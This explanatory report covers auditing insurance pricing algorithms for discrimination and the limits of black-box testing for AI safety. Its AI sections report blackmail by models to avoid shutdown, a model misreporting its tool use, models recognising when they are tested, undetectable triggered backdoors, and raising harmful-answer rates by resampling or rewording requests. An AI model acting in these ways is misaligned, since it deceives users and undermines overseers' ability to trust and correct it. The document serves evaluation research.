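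An audit should look at individual pairs as well as averages, as the gender results show. In the first audit, the median price difference between women and men was zero, but the differences ranged from €173 in women's favour to €187 in men's, even leaving out the most extreme 5% of pairs at each end. Some of these differences came from missing quotes. Among the pairs where the cheapest quote favoured the man most, the company that made him that offer was absent from the woman's results 84% of the time.

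A study of a comparison website measures the offers that reach a customer, which depend on more than any one pricing model. In 2014, using only seven profiles, IVASS had noticed that riskier drivers seemed to see fewer quotes, but couldn't tell whether the cause was technical or deliberate. With 2,160 profiles, the pattern was much clearer. One company appeared every time except for 18-year-olds, and another appeared every time except for drivers with the worst claims record. Timeouts are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

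Neither audit names the companies. An AlgorithmWatch reporter repeated the method and contacted four insurers. One of them, Genertel, denied using place of birth and objected that an invented customer's profile has no match in its databases, which can affect the price. Fabris and colleagues replied that the profiles only need to be plausible, since a real driver who isn't in the database also needs a valid quote. Their answer is convincing for ordinary combinations of age, car and address, but it would be weaker if an insurer checked details against outside records before setting the final price.

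Another insurer, Mps, told AlgorithmWatch that people who live away from their birthplace cost less to insure because they drive less and on quieter roads. That might justify a discount for a Neapolitan in Rome. But by the same reasoning, drivers born abroad should also pay less, and on the comparison website they paid more.

### When the forbidden characteristic is not on the form

American car insurers do not ask customers for their race, so a researcher cannot change the race on an application and request a second quote. The researcher can change the zip code, but a price difference between two zip codes may be legitimate if claims cost more in one of them. The researcher therefore needs a separate measure of risk in each zip code.

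Data on claims payments by zip code are scarce. For the 2017 study described in *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, ProPublica and Consumer Reports asked every state for them, and only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them. The journalists also obtained 30 million quotes from a commercial data company. Their main analysis used a single customer profile, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drove a 2016 Toyota Camry, and changed only where she lived. Repeating the analysis with all 44 customer profiles in the data gave similar results.

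For each insurer, the journalists fitted one curve relating premiums to average claims payments in minority zip codes, and another for the remaining zip codes. In Illinois, a zip code counted as minority if more than half its residents were not white. They then compared the two curves' average predicted premiums in the areas with higher payments. Of the 34 Illinois insurers, 33 charged at least 10% more in minority zip codes than in others with similar risk, and the remaining insurer charged 9% more.

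ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares Geico's quotes for the same teacher in two Chicago zip codes. In the mostly minority zip code, insurers had paid out about $172 a year per car in liability claims, and Geico quoted her $409. In the mostly white one, insurers had paid out $216, and Geico quoted her $338.

The insurance industry objected that an average across all insurers is a poor measure of any one insurer's risk. If a company attracts unusually costly drivers in a neighbourhood, its own claims could justify a higher price there. California's insurance department made the same criticism, and the Illinois department called the method incomplete and oversimplified.

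ProPublica answered that such differences were unlikely to raise prices in minority areas so consistently. It also found that one insurer, Nationwide, had disclosed its own losses in a California filing. Using those losses, the gap at a Nationwide subsidiary was 21%, compared with 14% using the state's data. This evidence is useful, but it covers only one company in a different state. The correlation between Nationwide's losses and the state's figures was only 0.43, which partly supports the industry's point that the average can be far from an individual insurer's experience. The Illinois result is therefore a good reason to demand each company's claims data, but it does not prove that any particular rate is unlawful.

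### Statistics for prices that never vary

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) analysed quotes from 34 Illinois insurers and found that every insurer failed a fairness test. It uses the same quotes as the 2017 study, so it does not independently confirm that study, but it adds a different way to calculate the uncertainty.

An auditor often starts with a regression, a simple equation fitted to the prices:

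price = a + b × (risk) + c × (minority zip code) + residual

The coefficient c estimates how much more an insurer charges in minority areas with similar risk. Its standard error indicates how much that estimate would typically vary if the auditor drew a new sample. The usual formula for the standard error assumes that the residual is random noise, equally large for every kind of customer. This assumption can be reasonable for claims, since one of two identical drivers may crash while the other does not, but an insurer's formula normally gives identical customers identical prices. The residual is then whatever the auditor's simple equation misses, such as the insurer's detailed territory multipliers, and it may well be larger in minority areas.

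Huang and Hooker instead use a "sandwich" estimator, which allows the size of the residuals to vary with the customer's characteristics. Statisticians developed it decades ago for uneven random noise. In the Illinois data, its standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times those from the usual formula, so an auditor can't make the usual formula safe just by adding a margin.

The correction matters more for their test of proxy discrimination, in which a permitted variable carries information about a forbidden one. The auditor fits the equation twice, once without the minority variable and once with it. If the coefficient on risk changes, the risk variable had been picking up part of the difference between minority and other areas. To decide whether the change could be chance, the auditor needs its standard error:

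SE(change)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two estimates move together. Suppose each has a standard error of 0.020 and their correlation is 0.99. An auditor who treats them as independent leaves out the covariance and gets a standard error of 0.028 for the difference, ten times the correct value of 0.0028. The correlation is so high because both equations describe the same prices. Huang and Hooker attribute the problem to prices being deterministic, but two regressions on the same noisy data would also share their noise, so auditors should include the covariance in either case.

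In the Illinois data, the corrected formula made the standard error of the change 92% smaller on average. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the change was 1.3 standard errors under the independent formula and 15.7 under the corrected one. None of the 34 insurers showed a statistically significant change under the independent formula, but all of them did under the corrected one. For 16 of them, the coefficient also changed by more than 10%, which was a second threshold.

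The jump from 0 to 16 flagged insurers shows how badly an unsuitable formula can mislead an audit. The figure of 16 depends on a threshold Huang and Hooker chose. One Geico company was just over it at 10.2%, while a Metropolitan company was just under it at 9.3%. The risk variable was the state's average claims cost, which may not be a rating factor in any of these insurers' plans. To show that an insurer relies on a proxy, an auditor would have to test the variables that insurer uses.

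Huang and Hooker also shift the burden of proof to the insurer. In an ordinary significance test, an insurer passes unless the data show a difference, so a small, uninformative sample helps it. In their test, an insurer passes only if the whole range of plausible values for the price gap lies within a stated tolerance. If that range is too wide to decide, the result is "insufficient information". This suits certification because a model should not pass merely because the test failed to find a problem.

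All 34 insurers failed, with estimated gaps of $34 to $158 a year. The result again depends on the tolerance. The insurer with the smallest gap charged about 9% more in minority areas, which was within the limit on the ratio between the two prices but exceeded a second limit of 5% of the average premium, taken from a Colorado draft rule for life insurance. Better standard errors do not resolve the objection about loss data, since Huang and Hooker also had to use the state's average claims cost.

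### What changes when the model answers in text

The Italian researchers could list every combination of the values they had chosen, but evaluators of frontier AI models cannot list every possible input. These models accept almost any text, and a small change of wording may matter. The outputs are also harder to compare. Researchers can compare two prices by subtracting one from the other, but a person or another model must judge whether an essay or a series of hundreds of actions was harmful.

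Frontier models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A single pair of answers is therefore weak evidence, and an evaluator using matched pairs has to repeat each request many times and compare rates. Even if a model gives harmful help in 3 of 100 attempts with one wording and 6 of 100 with another, chance could easily explain the difference.

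### Replaying old conversations through a new model

AI developers' records of what people asked their previous models resemble an insurer's book. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used such records to predict how new OpenAI models would behave after release. They took real conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about which tools the new model had used. They used the share of bad replies as the forecast and later compared it with the rate in real use.

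The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, covered only some of these types. The replay was right 92% of the time on those types, while the existing tests were right 54% of the time.

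For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, then compared them with a guess that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. On average, the replay was no more accurate than the guess. It beat the guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A replay is therefore most useful for spotting changes, which is why an insurance department wants to see a re-run of the book.

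The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, much as the Italian researchers had repeated identical requests. The rates still differed from those in real use, so most of the error came from the replay system rather than a change in what people asked. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

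An insurer's re-run avoids some of these difficulties because the new price doesn't change a customer's age or car. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on what the model has just written. Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply per conversation, but early experiments with longer replays did not produce meaningfully better forecasts.

Replaying work that involves tools is harder still, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. For coding work by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original records, a copy of the code and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When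 the imitating model worked without these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

Even a perfect replay of a million past conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. People may also use a more capable model for things they never asked of the old one, which the replay would not test.

Evaluators without access to a company's records can run a weaker version of this test. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, through each of three models. The resulting forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time. They were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. This makes the test somewhat useful, but not accurate enough to settle a close case.

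### When the developer knows the test

A model can also score well because its developer trained it on similar questions. Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in the test improved scores on the test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

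An evaluator with only the original test would have seen an improvement either way, and could not have known how narrow the effects of the direct training were. AI systems may also recognise a test or interfere with it, so a good result can be misleading.

An insurer gains less than an AI developer does from knowing the test cases in advance. It has to charge everyone according to the plan it filed, and an insurance department with the full formula can calculate the price for any other customer. An AI evaluator has no such formula, so it needs tests that the developer has not seen.

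## How much a finite number of queries can prove

Suppose an evaluator has tests that the developer has never seen, and the model passes all of them. How much this proves depends on how many tests there were and how the evaluator chose them. It also depends heavily on what the evaluator already knows about how the model works.

### After n clean tests

Let p be the share of uses in which a model fails. A randomly chosen test comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 50%, five tests in a row would come out clean only about 3% of the time, so five clean tests are fairly good evidence that p is lower than that. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and look for the failure rate that would make a clean run exactly that unlikely:

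(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95% upper bound. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs. When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
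| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.0001% |

The first two rows match the 5 to 10 sample records that the NAIC asks insurers for. The insurer normally picks those records, so even the weak bounds in those rows don't apply.

Medical researchers have long used the same formula. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small trials where no patient suffers a given harm. Its example is a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is below 31%. Drug regulators also use 3/n for side effects that nobody suffered in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating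 safety signals*. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is the highest plausible rate, not an estimate of the actual rate.

An evaluator needs about 3 million clean tests to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, because n clean tests can only rule out rates down to about 3/n. Even at that rate, a model used 10 million times a day would fail an average of 10 times a day. A clean run of 3,000 tests would be compatible with nearly 10,000 failures a day.

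A test this strict also rejects good models. A model that fails exactly once in a million uses would get through 3 million tests without a failure only 5% of the time, and a model ten times safer would do so 74% of the time. An evaluator can allow one failure, but then needs about 4.7 million tests for the same bound. If the developer changes the model to fix a failure, the count should start again, since the earlier tests were of a different model.

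With few tests, a clean result may hardly distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. A model that fails once in a million uses has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, and a model that fails ten times as often has a 99.0% chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of roughly independent tests, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are.

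### Whether the tests resemble use

The bound assumes that each test is an independent random draw from the same mix of inputs the model will receive in use, and that the evaluator recognises every failure. An insurer can come close to meeting these assumptions by drawing test customers from its current policyholders, but AI evaluators often can't, and their published results may not give a usable value of n.

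*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. None of these numbers can go straight into the formula as n. A bare "0%" is even less useful because it could mean no failures in 20 tests, which leaves an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate, or four failures in 1,000 tests, rounded down. The paper includes only one selected result per developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

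A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which records of its own behaviour came from evaluations. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI's replayed conversations were much harder to distinguish from real use, and the rate at which GPT-5.2 classified them as evaluations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, there is a limit to what any combination of tests can reveal about it.

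Misbehaviour rates in real use also change over time. Within a single release of a GPT-5 model, the typical rate varied more over time than it did between releases, although OpenAI's updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. A certificate that states a failure rate should therefore include the measurement period.

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, so evaluators must also make assumptions about how the steps combine. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the chance that an agent completes a task within a given number of attempts. Audits do not test these assumptions, though changing them can substantially change the certified number of attempts.

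### What an auditor gains from knowing the structure

So far the auditor has known nothing about how the model works. Now consider a rating plan with 20 factors, each with five levels. Assume the pricing model is deterministic, as Huang and Hooker say is usual, so one quote is enough to establish the price for one combination of characteristics.

Suppose the insurer discloses that the plan is purely multiplicative. The auditor starts with a quote for a baseline customer, say $600. Changing only the customer's age to under 25 gives $840, so the multiplier for youth is 840/600 = 1.40. Changing only the territory to a city centre gives $660, a multiplier of 1.10. Each of the 20 factors has four levels besides the baseline, so the auditor needs 20 × 4 = 80 further quotes, or 81 in all. These determine every price in the plan, apart from small rounding errors.

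Now suppose any two factors may interact. From the multipliers above, a young driver in a city centre should pay 600 × 1.40 × 1.10 = $924. If the quote is $1,050, this combination has an extra multiplier of 1,050/924, or about 1.14. There are 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations in which both factors differ from the baseline. That adds 190 × 16 = 3,040 quotes, for a total of 3,121.

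The same method works for a gradient boosting machine if the auditor knows how deep its trees are, since trees three splits deep let at most three factors interact. There are 1,140 ways to choose three factors from 20, each with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 new combinations, so the auditor needs 72,960 more quotes.

| What the auditor knows about the plan | Quotes needed to recover every price |
|---|---|
| Purely multiplicative | 81 |
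| Interactions between pairs of factors only | 3,121 |
| Trees at most three splits deep | 76,081 |
| Trees at most eight splits deep | About 9.7 billion |
| Nothing | 5^20, about 95 trillion |

If each of 20 factors can independently take any of five levels, there are 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, possible combinations. At 1,000 quotes a second, an auditor would need about 3,000 years to request a quote for every combination.

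An auditor with no information about structure can't avoid this by choosing quotes cleverly. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) gives the argument for a model whose answer to each input is either acceptable or not. If the auditor leaves even one input untested, a model that is acceptable everywhere and a model that is bad only on that input could have given the same answers so far. A method that always gives the right verdict must therefore test every input before it declares a model safe. Random sampling helps little if only one of N inputs is bad, because B different queries find it with probability B/N. With a billion quotes, the chance of finding a single indefensible price among the 95 trillion is about 1 in 95,000.

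Probing is strong, then, when the auditor has been told the structure of the plan or model. A quote takes the same effort in every row of the table, but the auditor learns far more from it when the plan is simple and the auditor knows that it is. The number of possible models matters less than whether the auditor can use their structure. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) illustrates this with two problems. If a model's behaviour depends on which one of 1,000 hidden branches it contains, an auditor needs 899 queries for a 90% chance of identifying the branch. A program that crosses a grid of 10 by 10 squares could be following any of 48,620 shortest routes, but the auditor can learn the whole route in 18 queries by asking for each move from the square where the last one ended.

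The auditor can use more quotes to check the insurer's description of the plan. After recovering a multiplicative plan from 81 quotes, the auditor can calculate the prices for 3,000 randomly drawn customers and compare them with the insurer's quotes. One mismatch too large to be rounding proves that the description is incomplete, perhaps because of an undisclosed price cap. If all 3,000 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the description is right for at least 99.9% of customers. A special rule for one rare type of customer could still go undetected, so the insurer's legal duty to charge what it filed remains important.

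An auditor with enough quotes to verify a whole plan can also copy it, and insurers may resist this for the same reasons they resist filing their models. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) treats this exposure as a separate drawback and counts how many individual predictions an audit reveals.

A frontier AI developer can't offer a description as useful as "purely multiplicative". The developer knows the model's full design, but in current designs any word of a prompt can affect how the model processes the others. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different 20-word prompts. Most of them are nonsense, but nobody has a rule for deciding which ones an auditor can safely skip.

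### Average failure rates and worst cases

A failure rate is an average over some mix of inputs. In car insurance, it is a reasonable guide to how many people a bad price will affect, because customers can't easily change their age or driving record to get that price. But people who want harmful help from an AI model choose their own words. If a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards would turn up once in a trillion random conversations, random tests will almost certainly miss it. Once someone finds it and posts it online, anyone can use it, and the old failure rate no longer applies.

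Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. Evaluators have to guess which inputs to test, and an attacker may use others. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can have behaviour, activated by a trigger, that no feasible black-box evaluation would detect.

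An attacker may be able to get a harmful answer just by repeating a request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. If a request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who makes it 1,000 times will get at least one with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

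Even rewordings that aren't designed to get round a model's safeguards can make a harmful answer much more likely. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 such ways each. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that the most effective rewording raised the chance that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator who had tested only the original wording, even 100,000 times, would probably have recorded no failures.

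### How much better queries can help

Auditors can choose their queries instead of drawing them at random. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study how many queries this saves when a regulator measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups in how often a model outputs yes. With random sampling, an estimate accurate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Accuracy to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 queries, and ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many.

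An auditor can use far fewer queries if it knows that the model is linear, which means that the model adds up weighted characteristics and outputs yes above a cutoff. The auditor varies one characteristic at a time to find the point at which the output changes, halving the remaining range with each query. For d characteristics that follow bell curves in both groups, this takes on the order of d queries, apart from logarithmic factors. With 20 characteristics, the reduction could be large. But Yan and Zhang also prove that sufficiently flexible families of models always include hard cases in which no method does much better than random sampling. The lesson is the same as in the rating plan, but here it applies to an average instead of every price.

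Their other result concerns a company that changes its model after the audit but keeps all the answers the auditor has already seen. Suppose the model always answers "no" for one group and may give any answer for each of the million people in the other. About two dozen random queries about the second group are enough to estimate the difference between the groups to within 25 percentage points, with 90% confidence. But if all of those answers were "no", the company could switch the second group's untested answers to "yes", and the estimate would be almost completely wrong. To guarantee the same accuracy whatever the company does to the untested answers, the auditor must query at least half a million people.

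A company can also reduce the auditor's work by doing most of the testing itself. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the company runs on the order of 1/g² evaluations to support a claim about its model's average behaviour, where g is the required precision, and the auditor checks only about 1/g. For a precision of 1%, the company would run roughly 10,000 evaluations and the auditor would check roughly 100, ignoring constant factors. This division of work, similar to that in an insurance filing, makes an average easier for the auditor to verify but does not protect against a rare input that an attacker might find.

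### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The strongest reply to these numbers is that a test with no harmful answers can still reveal how likely each prompt was to produce one. A model may refuse two prompts even though it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering the first harmfully and a one-in-a-billion chance of answering the second harmfully. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability for each prompt and use the highest values to predict what will happen across many more prompts.

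They found that the highest probabilities often grow in a regular way. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have at least a 10^−6 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the top 0.1% have at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the prompts are ten times as rare. If the pattern continues, it shrinks to about 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. The worst prompt among 100,000 would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing the harmful answer, though the evaluator has tested only 1,000 prompts and may never have seen a harmful answer. The actual method transforms the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fits a line to the ten highest.

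The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. They also forecast how often a prompt would make a harmful answer likely, and were off by a factor of about six or seven on average. An error of that size could turn a true rate of ten failures a day into a forecast of one or two, or about 65. Forecasts this accurate could warn a developer about a problem, but a certificate based on them would need a wide safety margin.

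For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write a specific harmful sentence. This is quick, but it requires access to the model's output probabilities and misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled repeated answers from the model, which an outsider could do, and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

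The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as those in real use, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. It also assumes that the pattern among the highest probabilities continues beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues checked the pattern only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models receive billions of prompts a day. They expect it to hold at that scale, but checking would have cost too much.

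Later work estimates the individual probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal computations to make it less safe, collect answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the original model gives a certain harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the altered one gives it 20% of the time, that answer will appear about 100 times in 500 answers from the altered model. Each appearance counts as 0.01/20 = 0.0005 of a failure, so the total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or the correct 0.01%. Five hundred answers from the original model would probably include no failures. In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. They also used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they checked the individual estimates against only 10,000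 direct samples per request, which is too few to confirm the smallest probabilities they report.

Another approach breaks a rare event into more common steps. A one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous stage has occurred. An evaluator can estimate each stage's probability from a modest sample and multiply the results. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to the internal computations of very small language models, for events with probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9. Its method often had the smallest error when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they probably should be in a safety certificate.

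In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and shift sampling effort towards half-written answers that look likely to end in failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on both small and large models. They too use the model's internal signals, in their case to choose those answers, so an evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can't run the method as designed.

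## Restricting inputs, and why the forbidden information comes back

If a pricing formula doesn't use a customer's sex as an input, two customers who differ only in sex must get the same price, and nobody has to request quotes to check. A rule about a model's inputs therefore seems to avoid the difficulty of testing for rare failures, but the forbidden information may still reach the model if an insurer has kept it under another name or a permitted input correlates with it.

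### What a reviewer has to check

A reviewer looking for a forbidden characteristic can start with the list of variables, but the characteristic can also enter through a sub-model, such as a vendor's score, or through a derived variable, which the insurer calculates from other fields. For example, an insurer barred from using marital status might have a variable for the number of years since a customer last changed surname. The reviewer therefore has to trace every variable back to the raw fields behind it.

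The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* reports that the insurer Citizens assigned each customer a "market discount code" between 1 and 99,999. Although its name doesn't indicate this, the code combined the customer's address changes, insurance score, driving history, previous insurance and vehicle history, and it determined which of two location factors the customer got.

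### Three ways to write a ban

| Regime | What insurers may not use | In force since | What they may still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, car insurance | Any factor that is not on an approved list | 1988 vote; the list has excluded sex since 2019 | Driving record, mileage, experience and approved extras |
| European Union | Sex | December 2012, for new contracts | Genuine risk factors that correlate with sex |
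| Michigan, car insurance | Sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, credit score, postal zone | July 2020 | Territory, insurance scores, some discounts |

California lists the factors insurers may use. Proposition 103 bases car insurance premiums on, in decreasing order of importance, the customer's driving safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. Insurers may add other factors, such as the type of vehicle, only if the commissioner has approved them as substantially related to the risk of loss. Credit scores are not on the list, so California did not need a separate rule to ban them. The regulations also keep the optional factors from outweighing the main three, so the insurance department has to check how much each factor affects the premium as well as which factors insurers use.

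The European ban covers only one characteristic, sex. A 2004 directive required equal treatment of men and women but let member states make an exception for insurance where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, challenged the exception, and in March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The European Commission's guidelines still allow insurers to charge more for cars with larger engines, even if men tend to drive them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. A regulator applying this rule has to decide whether a variable predicts claims by itself or only because it reveals the customer's sex.

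Michigan's law bans specific inputs and allows the rest. This is the easiest kind of ban to get around, because an insurer only needs a variable that the legislature did not name. For example, the law bans credit scores but allows insurance scores, which use much of the same information. Before the ban, all the insurers The Markup examined had used insurance scores and none had used credit scores. The law also restricts factors that can raise a premium but not discounts, although the two can have the same effect. A price of $1,000 with a 10% discount for students with good grades is the same as a price of $900 with a surcharge of about 11% for everyone else.

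### What happened to Michigan's postal zones

The Michigan law bans insurers from using postal zones but allows them to group customers by territory. For a 2024 report on how insurers used these territories, The Markup collected approved filings that the state's seven largest car insurers had submitted between May 2022 and August 2023. It could match five companies' territories to census data.

The reporters calculated a "location effect" for each territory by dividing its base rate, including any location multipliers, by the median for all of that insurer's territories. If the location-adjusted rate is $900 in one territory and the median is $600, the location effect is 1.5. The reporters then ranked each insurer's territories. On average across the five insurers, 64% of Black residents lived in the most expensive fifth of territories. For Auto Club, 58% of Black residents and about 7% of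 White residents lived in them.

Some of the new territories were far smaller than zip codes. State Farm divided Michigan into a grid of more than 176,000 squares. Along 8 Mile Road, Detroit's northern boundary, State Farm's location effects averaged about 40% higher just south of the road than just north of it. Residents of the southern squares were 88% Black, compared with 50% in the northern squares.

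Allstate also switched to a grid, and its filing shows most directly how a banned input can keep affecting prices. To avoid large changes in customers' premiums, the company calculated the new squares' rates from its old zip code rates. Of the squares where the location effect rose by at least 10% from one square to the next, 84% lay along a zip code boundary. Much of the zip code's effect on prices therefore remained after Allstate stopped using it as a variable.

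Only two companies' filings allowed a comparison from before to after the reform:

| Share of residents in the most expensive fifth of territories | Black residents, before and after | White residents, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Allstate | 67%, 69% | 19%, 28% |
| Liberty Mutual | 74%, 76% | 26%, 41% |

The racial gap narrowed at both companies. The share of Black residents rose by two points, which The Markup stresses, but the share of White residents rose by more. Some of the change comes from the new boundaries. Liberty Mutual replaced zip codes with the state's 83 counties, and the most expensive fifth of counties contains about half the population. The figures are good evidence that the ban left the pattern largely in place, but not that it made the pattern worse.

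The investigation's main limitation is that it did not compare the rates with claims. The reporters found no evidence that any company had set rates by race, and no conclusive correlation between race and location effect for Allstate, Liberty Mutual or State Farm. The location effects are only one part of a premium. Citizens' parent company pointed out that city customers tend to drive fewer miles, which lowers their premiums through another part of the formula.

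Several insurers attributed Detroit's rates to population density. The Markup checked this by looking only at the most densely populated fifth of each insurer's territories. Even there, the share of Black residents facing the highest location effects was on average 38 percentage points above the share of White residents. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because accident, repair and legal costs can vary between equally dense places. The state's insurance department objected that loss experience is the foundation of rates. The department receives that data with the filings, so it is much better placed than the reporters to settle the question.

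### Proxies that nobody chose

In Michigan, people deliberately replaced one geographical variable with another, but a learned model can make a similar substitution without anyone intending it. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as the use of a seemingly neutral practice that is valuable to a company at least partly because it tracks a protected characteristic. They argue that a model trained to predict costs will do this whenever the forbidden characteristic helps predict them and the available data do not more directly capture why it does.

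Removing the most obvious proxies does not solve the problem, because the training program then relies on less obvious ones. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of an insurer that removes genetic test results and family history. A model may still recover part of the same information from spending habits or location data. The more variables a company has, the less likely a reviewer is to remove every proxy. Better data can sometimes help, though. If young men have more accidents because they drive faster, measuring speed directly leaves less for a proxy for sex to predict.

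### Three prices for the same customer

The effect is easy to calculate. Let Y be a customer's claims cost, X the permitted characteristics and D the protected one. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, define three prices for a customer with X = x and D = d:

Best estimate: μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]

Protected variable dropped: μ(x) = E[Y | X = x] = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

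Discrimination-free: h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) × P(d)

E stands for an expected value, P for a probability, and the sums run over all values of d. The best estimate uses everything the insurer knows. The price with the protected variable dropped is what a model learns when the insurer deletes that column from the data. It averages the best estimates, weighting each by how common that group is among customers with the same permitted characteristics. The discrimination-free price also averages the best estimates, but with the same weights for every customer.

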